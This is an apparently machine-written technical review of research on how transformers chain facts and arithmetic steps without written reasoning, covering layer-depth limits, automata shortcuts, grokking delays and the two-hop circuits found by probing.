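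The number of layers each model needed suggests why. BERT could learn the four-variable chains with only two layers if it had enough attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), so it can't have resolved one variable per layer. ALBERT needed at least four layers for the fourth variable and at least six for near-perfect accuracy on the fifth, roughly as expected if it repeats the same operation for each link. Redman and colleagues describe ALBERT's solution as similar to a loop in a computer program, and BERT's as a shortcut.

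They then trained the networks on several sets of symbols in turn and tested them on chains that combined the sets, and both networks failed. Adding training data that gradually combined the sets restored ALBERT's performance but not BERT's, which suggests that a shortcut can be hard to replace once a network has learned it. Both networks have two-way attention, so access to the whole problem isn't enough to ensure that a network follows the chain.

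### A shortcut, or too few examples?

Lin and colleagues attribute the failures on shuffled sums to the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that a network might fail on the hardest problems because it has seen too few of them in training. The chance that all four later steps subtract a variable is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so only about 98 of the 25,000 five-step templates have this form.

The checks in the paper's appendix help distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems in random order, by the number of subtracted variables. The network in the first row started with random weights, and the others with pretrained weights from GPT-2 Medium or Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba.

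| Network | Starting weights | Five-step templates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | Random | 25,000 | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Pretrained | 25,000 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Pretrained | 50,000 | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Pretrained | 500,000 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretrained | 25,000 | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

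Rarity can't explain the result in the first row, because problems with exactly one subtracted variable make up 42 percent of the five-step data, or about 10,500 templates. They are more common than problems with none, yet accuracy is 9 percent on them and 90 percent on problems with none. The network's answers to them mostly fit the signed sum. Doubling the number of layers to 24 didn't improve accuracy when Lin and colleagues trained from scratch.

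For the pretrained GPT-2 Medium, rarity is a much better explanation. A signed sum would be right on about 4 percent of problems with one or two subtracted variables, but this network got 90 percent right with one and 83 percent with two. Its accuracy collapsed only on the less common combinations, and more data helped. About 195 of 50,000 templates would be expected to have four subtracted variables, compared with about 1,950 of 500,000. Accuracy on these problems rose from 8 to 26 and then to 44 percent. Accuracy was similar in forward and reverse order, at about 25 percent and then 45 percent.

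Lin and colleagues call the benefit of more data slight, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase in accuracy on the rarest problems. Their claim that the underlying flaw remains is more persuasive. A network that handled each step separately wouldn't need many examples of problems with four subtracted variables, because the individual step makes up a quarter of all later steps. The forward-order network handled such combinations even in problems longer than any it was trained on. The pretrained networks probably learned more than the shortcut but less than a general procedure, perhaps separate solutions for different patterns of signs.

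Adding more premise orders didn't solve the problem. In an early experiment with GPT-2 Medium, Lin and colleagues included every order of every template, 7.6 million problems in total. The network quickly overfitted, and its error on new problems hardly fell. In a second version, they repeated the shorter problems more often to match their share in the set with five orders. This lowered the error slightly, but accuracy on problems with four subtracted variables was still between 6 and 16 percent.

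Among pretrained GPT-2 models, Medium did better than Small, but the two larger versions did no better than Medium. Qwen2.5-1.5B did considerably better on the rarest problems, scoring 40 percent in forward order, 69 percent in reverse and 61 percent in random order. It differs from GPT-2 in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

In the LEGO experiments, a pretrained BERT handled longer chains much better than a BERT trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the advantage might come from two attention patterns in the pretrained network, one connecting identical tokens wherever they appear in the text and the other connecting neighbouring tokens. They showed that it didn't come from knowing the meaning of "=" or "-", since replacing those symbols with arbitrary tokens made no difference.

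To test this, they trained a new BERT to imitate the two patterns on random data before it saw any LEGO problems. This gave it much of the pretrained model's advantage. To find the premise that defines a variable, a network must connect identical tokens. If pretraining gives GPT-2 a similar ability, this could explain why the pretrained version can solve many of the shuffled problems that the version trained from scratch can't. Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and among their GPT-2 models with rotary embeddings, they saw a benefit from pretraining only in the Medium size.

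The pretrained networks also respond differently to premise order. On five-step problems with three subtracted variables, GPT-2 Medium with 25,000 templates scored 97 percent in forward order and 6 percent in reverse. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 62 percent in forward order and 90 percent in reverse. A network that just adds signed numbers without regard to order can't produce gaps this large, so both networks must use premise order in some way.

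Whether a model is more accurate in forward or reverse order may hint at its method. Forward order suits a network that passes each result to the next step, while a network that works out each number's final sign before adding is better suited to reverse order, because every step that could reverse the sign has already appeared by the time the network reaches the number. On this reading, GPT-2 Medium would be closer to passing results along and Qwen closer to counting sign reversals. But GPT-2 Medium's accuracy in forward order drops from 97 percent with three subtracted variables to 5 percent with four, and a reliable step-by-step routine would not produce such a drop.

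## How many layers and how much data does a longer chain need?

When a small transformer had to combine stored facts, each extra hop took about one more layer and between four and ten times as many training questions. This pattern doesn't hold for every kind of chain. In theory, a transformer can compute many chains exactly with far fewer layers than steps, because it can merge steps instead of doing them one by one. The number of layers it needs depends on what the steps are, and training doesn't always produce a solution that merges them.

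### The data needed for each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". They split the people into five groups of 100 and used the relations to link each person to random members of the next group, so every chain that starts in the first group can run for four hops without repeating a person. "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" is a two-hop question.

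The training text contained every fact, in a short profile of each person, and a sample of questions with their answers but no intermediate steps. Yao and colleagues trained separate twelve-layer GPT-2 networks from scratch for two, three and four hops, and tested them on held-out questions. For the longer chains, they started with the number of training questions they had used for two hops and increased it until the networks learned the task. They repeated the experiment with 250 people and 10 relations.

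| Relations | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 99.8% | not tested |
| 10 | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 96.4% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

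Yao and colleagues describe the growth in required data as exponential. The figures fit, but they cover only three chain lengths, and the two-hop amounts may be larger than necessary because nobody tried smaller ones. Accuracy rises abruptly with more data. With 20 relations and four hops, it went from 6 percent with one million questions to 100 percent with two million.

The share of possible questions that the network needed fell from half at two hops to an eighth at four. The total number needed still rose, because each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by the number of relations. GPT-2 Medium and Large needed the same amounts of data as the small network with 10 relations, and so did a pretrained GPT-2 with 20 relations.

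Yao and colleagues tested whether the four-hop task needs more data because the chain is longer or because there are more combinations. They allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, which left 40,000 possible questions, the same as for two hops. The network then learned the task from the original 20,000 questions, and the amount of data it needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the combinations are the main cause. However, fixing the first two relations may also shorten the chain. Each starting person then always leads to the same person two hops later, and the network could learn that as a single link.

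### One hop per layer

Linear probes and activation patching indicate that the four-hop network looks up one person after another. The last token before the answer was the only position where the probes could identify the person reached at every hop. In the ordered sums, by contrast, the intermediate results appeared at the ends of successive premises. The difference arises because the questions name the starting person near the end, so earlier positions have no information about who the question is about.

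In the patching test, Yao and colleagues substituted states from questions that led to a different person at one hop but the same people at the others. Changing the first-hop person had the strongest effect in the first layer. Changing the second-hop person had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and changing people at later hops had an effect in still higher layers.

They also trained shallower networks on the 10-relation data, with the amounts that had been enough for twelve layers.

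| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

In experiments by Yao and colleagues, networks needed three layers to exceed 90 percent accuracy on two hops, four layers for three hops and five for four. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and more data might have helped the shallower networks.

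They also prove a lower bound on depth. If a transformer has L layers, H attention heads per layer and vectors of d numbers with p bits each, then for some sets of relations a chain of k hops requires

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof counts how much information can reach the end of the question. The relations come before the person's name, so what the network computes at the relation tokens doesn't depend on the person. Information about the relations can reach the four tokens from the name onwards only through attention, which delivers one vector per head, per layer and per token, or 4LHdp bits in all. Those bits must determine the right answer for every possible starting person. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose combinations over k hops give at least (3/2)ᵏ different mappings from people to people. Distinguishing between these mappings takes more than k/2 bits, which gives the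 bound.

The proof assumes that the network attends to the same places whoever the question is about. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable but don't know whether the proof needs it. The bound is also far too weak to explain their results. For the small GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The evidence that two, three and four hops need successively more layers comes from the experiments.

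### Merging steps to save layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that the number of layers doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of steps. They study automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of possible states. An automaton reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol and the current state determine the next state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

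Here q is the state, σ is the symbol and δ is the rule for updating the state. In an ordered sum modulo 23, the state is the running value, from 0 to 22, and each premise is a symbol that changes it.

Suppose the running value is 8 and four steps remain: subtract 3, add 4, subtract the result from 3, and add 5. Working through them gives 5, 9, 17 and 22. The alternative is the pairwise merging described earlier, which combines the steps before applying them to the 8:

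| Round | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x - 3, then x + 4 | 3 - x, then x + 5 |
| After one merger | x + 1 | 8 - x |
| After two mergers | 7 - x | |

Applying 7 - x to 8 gives -1, which is 22 modulo 23. The mergers in each round don't depend on one another, so a single layer can do all of them. Each round halves the number of remaining steps, so eight steps take three rounds and 1,024 steps take ten. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

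Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than there are steps. These shortcuts give the right answer for every input, unlike the signed sum in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

Some automata need only a constant number of layers, however long the input is. The simplest example tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. One attention layer can count all the 1s at once, and the feed-forward network can then convert the count to odd or even. Liu and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to extend this result to all solvable automata, which can be broken down into counters and memory cells, each simple enough for a single layer. Non-solvable automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements, can't have a constant-depth solution unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and theorists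 believe they are not.

These theorems are compatible with Yao and colleagues' results because merging stored facts takes much more information than merging sums. Two sums merge into another short rule, such as x + 1. Merging "instructor" and "teacher" gives a table that lists the teacher of each person's instructor, and no formula can shorten it because the links are random. Identifying one person in a group of 100 takes about 7 bits, while a table for the whole group takes more than 600. In the halving construction, the vectors grow with the number of states, and the feed-forward width grows with the square of that number.

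The trained network apparently didn't perform such mergers. When Yao and colleagues replaced feed-forward outputs at the relation tokens, the answer changed only if the replacement was in the first layer, so higher layers probably weren't combining the relations at those tokens.

### A shallow exact solution for sums modulo 23

Liu and colleagues' theorem has a consequence for the arithmetic problems that Lin and colleagues' networks failed to solve, though this consequence is a derivation rather than an experimental result.

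Each step after the first changes the running value x by one of the 46 rules, to x + c or -x + c with c from 0 to 22. Applying two rules in a row always has the same effect as applying one of the 46, and each rule can be undone, so the rules form a group. The group is solvable, meaning that it can be broken down into parts in which order doesn't matter. One part is the 23 rules of the form x + c, which give the same result in any order. The other is whether each rule reverses the sign of x, and these reversals can also be counted in any order.

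By the theorem, a constant number of layers is enough for ordered sums of any length. The general construction is no use for a twelve-layer network, because its depth grows with |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states, and for 23 states this expression is already in the thousands. But counting sign reversals before adding, the method considered earlier for the ordered sums, is much shallower. In the same notation as before for the signs and numbers, let Sₖ be +1 if an even number of variables has been subtracted up to step k, and -1 otherwise. Then the result after m steps is

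vₘ = Sₘ(n₀ + S₁t₁n₁ + S₂t₂n₂ + … + Sₘtₘnₘ).

With a = 6 + 2, b = 3 - a and c = 4 + b, the signs S₁, S₂ and S₃ are +1, -1 and -1. The formula correctly gives -(6 + 2 - 3 - 4) = -1, which is 22 modulo 23. Once the network has collected the tokens of each premise, one layer can count the reversals so far and the next can add the signed numbers. This takes only a few layers if the network can represent the counts and sums accurately.

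Shuffled premises need a different method, because their positions don't show which reversals come first. The network can start from the question and work backwards, one premise at a time. To find c, it first looks up the premise for c, which makes the answer b + 4. It then looks up the premise for b, which makes the answer 7 - a, and finally the premise for a, which gives 7 - 8 = -1. At each stage it has to store only a variable name, a sign and a number. It can do this at the last token, where every premise is visible, so the order of the premises doesn't matter.

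A five-step problem takes five of these lookups. Even at two layers each, they would use only ten of the network's twelve layers, leaving two to process the premises. The low accuracy on shuffled five-step problems therefore seems to come from a failure to learn the task rather than from too few layers. This would also explain why doubling the depth to 24 layers didn't help the network trained from scratch.

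### Exact solutions are hard to learn reliably

A theorem that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-style transformers of up to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, at least one network exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new sequences, with far fewer layers than steps.

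Each result is the best of 20 training runs. Training was unstable, and some networks became less accurate as it continued. The training data also gave the correct state after every symbol. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these states on the task with five objects, the transformers could fail to learn it, while an LSTM, an older type of network that updates its state one symbol at a time, still learned it. Lin and colleagues gave their networks similarly little information during training, only the final value.

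The solutions were also brittle. Networks that tracked whether the number of 1s was odd or even had trained on sequences in which, on average, half the symbols were 1s. Their accuracy fell when the test sequences had a different proportion, and they did worse on counts that had been rare in training. One would expect this from a network that counts the 1s and has learned which counts are odd. The method is exact in principle, though the learned version fails on counts it has hardly seen.

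Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped but didn't solve the problem. The LSTM kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did a transformer that wrote out its intermediate states and gave more weight to recent tokens.

### When the facts are in the prompt

Facts in the prompt are easier to merge than facts in the weights. Combining the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) gives a short stretch of chain from 1 to 3, with no need for a table covering every possible starting point. Tian and colleagues worked out how many such lookups a transformer can do in one forward pass, assuming that its vectors are large enough. With L layers, the maximum is between

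2ᴸ⁻¹ - 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ - 1)/2,

depending on the order of the facts. The first layer joins the two items in each pair. Every later layer can at least double the length of the stretches by merging neighbours. It can triple the length if a middle stretch merges with both of its neighbours at once, but causal attention allows this only when both come earlier in the text.

| Layers | Steps possible in any order | Steps possible in the best order |
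|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |

Their trained networks came close to these limits. A two-layer network was perfect at one step but got 8.4 percent right at two. The three-layer network described earlier was perfect at three steps but got 46.1 percent right at four and 25.1 percent at five. The training curves for four steps level off slightly below that 46.1 percent, at 35 to 40 percent. The longer tasks had more training data, with 1.2 million examples for three steps, 6 million for four and 30 million for five.

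The drop at four steps fits the theory well. When the facts are in random order, the third comes after both the second and the fourth in one problem out of three. With about 90 percent accuracy on those problems and 20 percent on the rest, the network would get about 43 percent overall. Five-step problems exceed the limit in every order, so some of the correct answers there are presumably guesses among the candidates the network couldn't rule out.

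Using fewer layers in this way requires larger vectors, because each position must store several items at once. On three-step problems, the three-layer network reached 12 percent accuracy with vectors of length 128, 72 percent with 256 and 99.6 percent with 512. A four-layer network, which has enough layers to do one lookup at a time, quickly approached 100 percent with vectors of length 128.

### Rules with more than one premise

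A conclusion may also depend on several earlier results at once. Vompa and Tammet studied this with logical rules such as "if A and B, then C". The network receives facts, a list of rules and a query, and must predict whether the query can be proved. They trained it on randomly generated problems that needed up to six successive deductions, and tested it on differently structured problems that needed up to twelve. Guessing would be right about half the time.

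| Layers | Immediate answer, up to 6 steps | Immediate answer, 7 to 12 steps | Written steps, up to 6 steps | Written steps, 7 to 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 62.7% | 97.4% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 98.7% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 100% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 98.3% |

It took 48 layers for immediate answers to come reliably within one percentage point of written reasoning on problems of up to six steps. On longer problems of this kind, even 128 layers weren't enough. Extra attention heads were a poor substitute, since an eight-layer network with 16 heads instead of four reached only 90.6 percent on the shorter problems. (These networks have no feed-forward parts, so their layer counts aren't directly comparable with those in the other experiments.)

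The number of premises per rule seems to determine whether merging is practical. Two one-premise rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", combine into another one-premise rule. Two three-premise rules combine into a rule with up to five premises, and further mergers add more. Vompa and Tammet used a probe to find the layer at which an eight-layer network reached its answer. This took about as many layers as the logarithm of the number of steps with one-premise rules, but about as many layers as steps with three-premise rules. The same network may therefore merge steps when the combined rules stay short and otherwise work through them in order. Neither method explains why six steps would require 48 layers.

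All the networks in the table use bidirectional attention over the facts and rules. Across the eight-layer configurations, this raised the accuracy of immediate answers on problems of up to six steps by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though the gain varied widely. With the other training aids in place, accuracy rose from 77.7 percent with causal attention to 85.7 percent. Without them, bidirectional attention made no difference, and accuracy stayed at 56.8 percent.

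In Vompa and Tammet's experiments, extra depth did not help networks trained on immediate answers alone, which scored 65.6 percent with eight layers, 53.9 percent with 16 and 61.6 percent with 32. The networks in the table, which did benefit from extra depth, were also trained on written proofs, with attention blocked between the proofs and the immediate answers.

### Starting with shorter chains

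Training a network on short chains first can also make a long chain easier to learn. Yao and colleagues got a large improvement this way using only questions and answers, with no written proofs. For the four-hop task, they began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, without changing the total number of training updates.

With 20 relations, the network now reached 100 percent accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. It also needed 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, so the total was about a ninth of the original number. The test excluded four-hop questions that contained a shorter question from the training data, since the network could have used a memorised answer to skip part of the chain.

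The order of training made a large difference. When Yao and colleagues mixed the same short questions with the four-hop ones from the start, the network still needed two million four-hop questions. Mixing helped more with 10 relations, where it cut the number needed from 80,000 to 40,000, but starting with short chains cut it to 20,000. Even with short chains first, longer chains needed more data. With 20 relations, the network needed 40,000 three-hop questions to learn three hops and 100,000 four-hop questions to learn four.

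Patching at successive points in training suggests why the order matters. In the network trained only on four-hop questions, the lookups for the first three hops appeared almost together, after about 17,000 of the 40,000 updates. In the network that began with short chains, the first lookup appeared during the two-hop stage, and each later stage added another to the existing ones.

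## Why does fact-chaining appear only long after memorization?

The best-supported explanation is that a network can memorize answers quickly, but looking up two facts in a row requires a second store of facts, which takes much longer to build. Wang and colleagues found that a small transformer first memorized its two-hop training examples, then needed about 50 times as much training to reliably combine facts in new ways. They argue that the network eventually adopts the method that takes longer to learn because it fits the same data with far fewer stored facts. Later experiments support much of this account but raise doubts about what changes during the delay.

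### The experiment

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 facts linking it to random other entities, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. Two-hop training examples could use 38,000 of these facts (95 percent), while the other 2,000 appeared in training only as single facts. Each entity and relation is one token, so a two-hop question such as "Barack, wife, born in" has three tokens, and the network has to predict the fourth.

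The network was an eight-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch on all the atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop facts. About 722,000 two-hop facts were possible, because each of the 38,000 facts ends at an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own. Training therefore covered 38 percent of the combinations, and the test questions came from the rest.

Accuracy on the training data passed 99 percent after about 14,000 updates, or some 23 passes through the data. Up to that point, the network had never got more than 9.2 percent of the held-out combinations right. Its accuracy then kept rising and was almost perfect after roughly 700,000 updates. (It never combined any of the 2,000 facts that training had kept single, which is a separate failure.)

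### Why the ratio of facts matters

The length of the delay depended strongly on the number of inferred facts in training per atomic fact. Wang and colleagues define this ratio as

φ = (two-hop facts in training) / (atomic facts allowed into two-hop examples).

In the experiment above, the ratio is 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2. The network generalized sooner at higher ratios. At 18.0 the delay disappeared, and the network got 96.7 percent of the held-out combinations right before it had finished fitting its training data. But at that ratio the training data covered about 95 percent of all possible combinations, so few were left to generalize to.

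Dataset size mattered much less. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities but kept the ratio at 9.0, the gap between the training and test curves stayed about the same, measured in passes through the data. Each pass through a larger dataset takes more updates, so total computation still grows with size. Earlier researchers explained grokking as depending on a critical amount of data, but Wang and colleagues propose that the mix of data matters instead.

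*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation. Suppose that "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both lead to Michelle. If the training data give the same birth year and the same employer after both phrases, that is evidence that the phrases are interchangeable. The network can then take a birthplace that appeared in training only for Malia's mother and use it for Barack's wife. Chang and colleagues trained networks on random two-step functions and counted how many such shared contexts supported each test question. Accuracy rose much earlier on questions with more support.

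The same count applies to Wang and colleagues' data. At a ratio of 7.2, each first hop appears with about 7 of its 19 possible second relations, so two first hops that lead to the same bridge entity share 2.7 second relations on average. The average is 0.7 at a ratio of 3.6 and 17 at a ratio of 18.0. Adding entities doesn't change these averages, as long as each entity still has 20 facts.

When the number of facts per entity also grows, the necessary ratio of two-hop examples to atomic facts does seem to rise with the number of entities. In Chang and colleagues' task, any token can follow any other, so the number of atomic facts grows with the square of the number of tokens. The number of two-hop examples needed to avoid a long delay grew faster, as the number of tokens to the power 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens would therefore raise the necessary ratio by about 20 percent. The exponent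 was much the same for GPT-2 models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer updates but otherwise behaved the same way.

A network can get stuck at memorizing when its training data has a low ratio of inferred to atomic facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer at a ratio of two, and its accuracy on held-out combinations stayed below 32 percent through 3,000 passes. Real text collections may have even lower ratios. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) report in *Grokking in the Wild* that 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set, has only about one inferred fact for every two atomic ones. After they added facts generated by a language model, some of them false, a GPT-2 with 124 million weights grokked and reached almost 100 percent accuracy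 on questions that compare two entities.

Abramov and colleagues describe the necessary ratio as a threshold, somewhere between 3.6 for slow generalization and 18 for fast. Since the ratio mainly changes how quickly a model generalizes, any such threshold must depend partly on how long the experimenter trains the model.

### Finding the two-hop circuit

Wang and colleagues examined how the network processed 300 training examples at a ratio of 9.0, at several points in training. They used the logit lens and causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the tracing, they swapped in internal states from a question with one token changed, such as "wife" replaced by another relation that led to a different answer. They measured the strength of the connection by the share of examples in which a swap changed the top prediction.

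After grokking, the important connections formed a simple circuit, meaning a set of states and connections that together carry out a computation:

| Part of the network | At "wife" | At "born in" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layers, up to layer 5 | Look up Barack's wife and store "Michelle" | Carry the relation "born in" upward |
| Upper layers, from layer 5 to layer 8 | Supply "Michelle" to the last position | Look up when Michelle was born and output "1964" |

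In layer 5, the state at "born in" did not depend on Barack or on "wife". The second lookup therefore began only in later layers, where the last position could combine the relation with Michelle.

The two halves of the circuit developed at different times. When the network had just finished memorizing its training data, "Michelle" was already readable at the "wife" position, but replacing that state had little effect on the answer. During grokking, the effect of replacing it grew greatly, and "born in" became easier to read from layer 5 at the last position. Wang and colleagues infer that the network was gradually building the second hop. Before that, it had mostly linked the three tokens of each training question directly to the answer.

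The bridge entity appears so early because the atomic fact "Barack, wife, Michelle" begins with the same two tokens as the two-hop question. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that, under causal attention, the state at "wife" is therefore identical in both. (This is not the Ye team that generated the word problems.) To learn the atomic fact, the network must produce "Michelle" at that position, whether or not it uses that output to answer the two-hop question.

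This overlap depends on which tokens the network is trained to predict. Wang and colleagues train it to predict only the last entity of each fact, while language models normally learn to predict every token. In a two-hop sentence, the token after "Barack's wife's" is another relation, so training on every token pushes the network towards predicting "born in" at about the point where it would need "Michelle". Zhang and Chen saw this effect in one of their looped transformers. It got only 2 to 4 percent of held-out combinations right when trained on every token, but at least 99 percent when they removed this one prediction from the training objective.

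### Why the circuit replaces memorized answers

Memorization and fact-chaining both fit the training data, but they require different amounts of storage. A network that memorizes has to store every atomic fact and every two-hop answer. The fact-chaining circuit stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and stores the ones used as second hops again in the upper layers. This adds up to at most 80,000 facts, or two full copies, no matter how many two-hop examples the training data contain.

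| Ratio | Two-hop facts in training | Total to memorize | Most the circuit needs to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 80,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 518,800 | 80,000 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 |

Memorizing takes almost four times as much storage as the circuit at a ratio of 7.2, and nine times as much at 18.0. Changing the number of entities multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the relative difference stays the same. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason dataset size has so little influence.

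Weight decay turns this saving into an advantage during training. It shrinks the weights slightly at every update, so the network keeps only what the training examples continually reinforce. A memorized answer to "Barack, wife, born in" helps with only that question, while the fact that Michelle was born in 1964, stored in the upper layers, helps with every two-hop question that reaches Michelle and then asks for her birth year. At a ratio of 7.2, the training data contains on average about seven such questions for each fact. By relying more on the circuit, the network can give the right answers equally high scores with smaller weights.

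This argument comes from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which applied it to modular arithmetic. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar process mathematically, for problems with continuous outputs. The weights first move quickly to a solution that fits the data. Weight decay then moves them slowly through other solutions that also fit, towards smaller values. If the argument is right, stronger weight decay should shorten the delay, and Wang and colleagues found that it did.

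Counting facts explains why the circuit eventually prevails over memorization, but not why memorization comes first. One likely reason is that each memorized answer reduces the training error on its own, while a fact stored in the upper layers helps only if the bridge entity reaches those layers in a form they can use.

Measurements of storage capacity give independent evidence that trained networks keep two copies of the facts. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million weights on facts about invented people. Using an earlier estimate that a transformer can store about two bits per weight, they asked which method of answering two-hop questions would fit within that limit. With 17 relations between people, memorizing each two-hop answer separately would take about 17 times as much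 storage as a single copy of the facts. The results fitted two copies best, except when the networks wrote out the intermediate step, where they fitted one.

Johnston and colleagues caution that this evidence isn't conclusive, partly because it tests the storage limit and the proposed method together. They also found that some very small networks kept memorizing two-hop answers when composing facts would have worked better.

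### Is weight decay the cause?

Experiments on modular arithmetic show that grokking can also happen without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks generalized late even though their weights kept growing. Grokking therefore doesn't always require shrinking weights, although they may still explain the delay in fact chains. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the optimizer's built-in tendencies could favour the circuit.

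Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of weight size more directly. They trained small networks on modular addition while holding the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training. The networks grokked at a range of weight sizes, but the delay grew exponentially with size. According to their fitted curve, weights 10 percent larger roughly double the delay. On this evidence, weight size controls how soon a network generalizes, but the weights don't have to reach a particular size first.

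Their result may not carry over to Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 network, because its normalization layers rescale internal states and so weaken the link between the size of the weights and what the network computes. Truong and colleagues found that such layers altered the effect. Stronger weight decay speeds up fact-chaining, which is direct evidence that weight decay plays a role in that task, but nobody has tested by the same method whether smaller weights are the reason.

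### Comparing two facts

Wang and colleagues ran a second task that also requires two facts, but the network can look up each one without the other. They gave 1,000 entities a value from 1 to 20 for each of 20 attributes, such as age. Each question names an attribute and two entities, and the answer is one of three labels, such as "younger", "contemporary" or "older" for age. They used 90 percent of the values in training comparisons and presented the rest only as single facts.

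The network again generalized only after a long delay, but this time it also learned to compare values that had never appeared in a training comparison. Causal tracing and the logit lens showed a parallel circuit. The lower layers look up both values at once, each at its own entity's position, and the upper layers compare them and choose the label.

In the comparison task, both lookups happen in the same layers, so one copy of the facts is enough. A value that the network learned as a single fact is already stored where the comparison uses it. In the two-hop task, by contrast, a fact that never served as a second hop has no copy in the upper layers.

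The comparison task also shows that a second copy of the facts isn't necessary for a long delay. At a ratio of 7.2, memorization requires storing 129,600 comparisons in addition to the 20,000 values, while the parallel circuit needs only the values and a rule for comparing them. The efficiency argument therefore predicts a late switch in both tasks, as observed.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the set-aside values out of training entirely. They trained the network on only some of the comparisons involving those values, and it then compared pairs of entities whose values it had never been given with 99.3 percent accuracy. Examining the network showed that it had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time, got at most 37.3 percent right with the facts in the prompt, compared with 33.3 percent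 for guessing.

### Three stages of learning

Wang and colleagues' two-hop test for set-aside facts used two of them in each question. Ye and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2 on data of the same size and ratio, but also tested questions that mixed a set-aside fact with an ordinary one. This revealed a further stage:

| Stage | What the network can answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The training examples |
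| 2 | New combinations of facts that appeared in two-hop training |
| 3 | New combinations whose first fact appeared only singly in training |

The last stage took much longer than the second, and some runs lasted up to three weeks. The network never learned to use a set-aside fact as the second hop.

Atomic facts were helpful but not essential. When Ye and colleagues trained a network on two-hop examples alone, it still learned to answer new combinations, though considerably later than a network also trained on the atomic facts. Each two-hop example contains indirect evidence about its bridge entity, as in Chang and colleagues' account. Atomic facts speed up learning because they directly train the state at the first relation.

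Second hops had a stricter requirement, because the network had to see a fact used in that position during training. Ye and colleagues removed every training example that used certain ordinary facts as a second hop, but kept examples that used them as a first hop. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, while its performance on other questions didn't change. This happened whether or not training also included the facts on their own. The network also learned to use facts as second hops earlier if they appeared there more often. Both results follow from the circuit, since only examples with a fact in second place train the network to store it in the upper layers.

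Ye and colleagues also confirmed that the bridge entity is readable before the network can use it. The table shows how often the logit lens identified the bridge entity in layer 5 at the first relation.

| First fact | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared in two-hop training | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Appeared only singly | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

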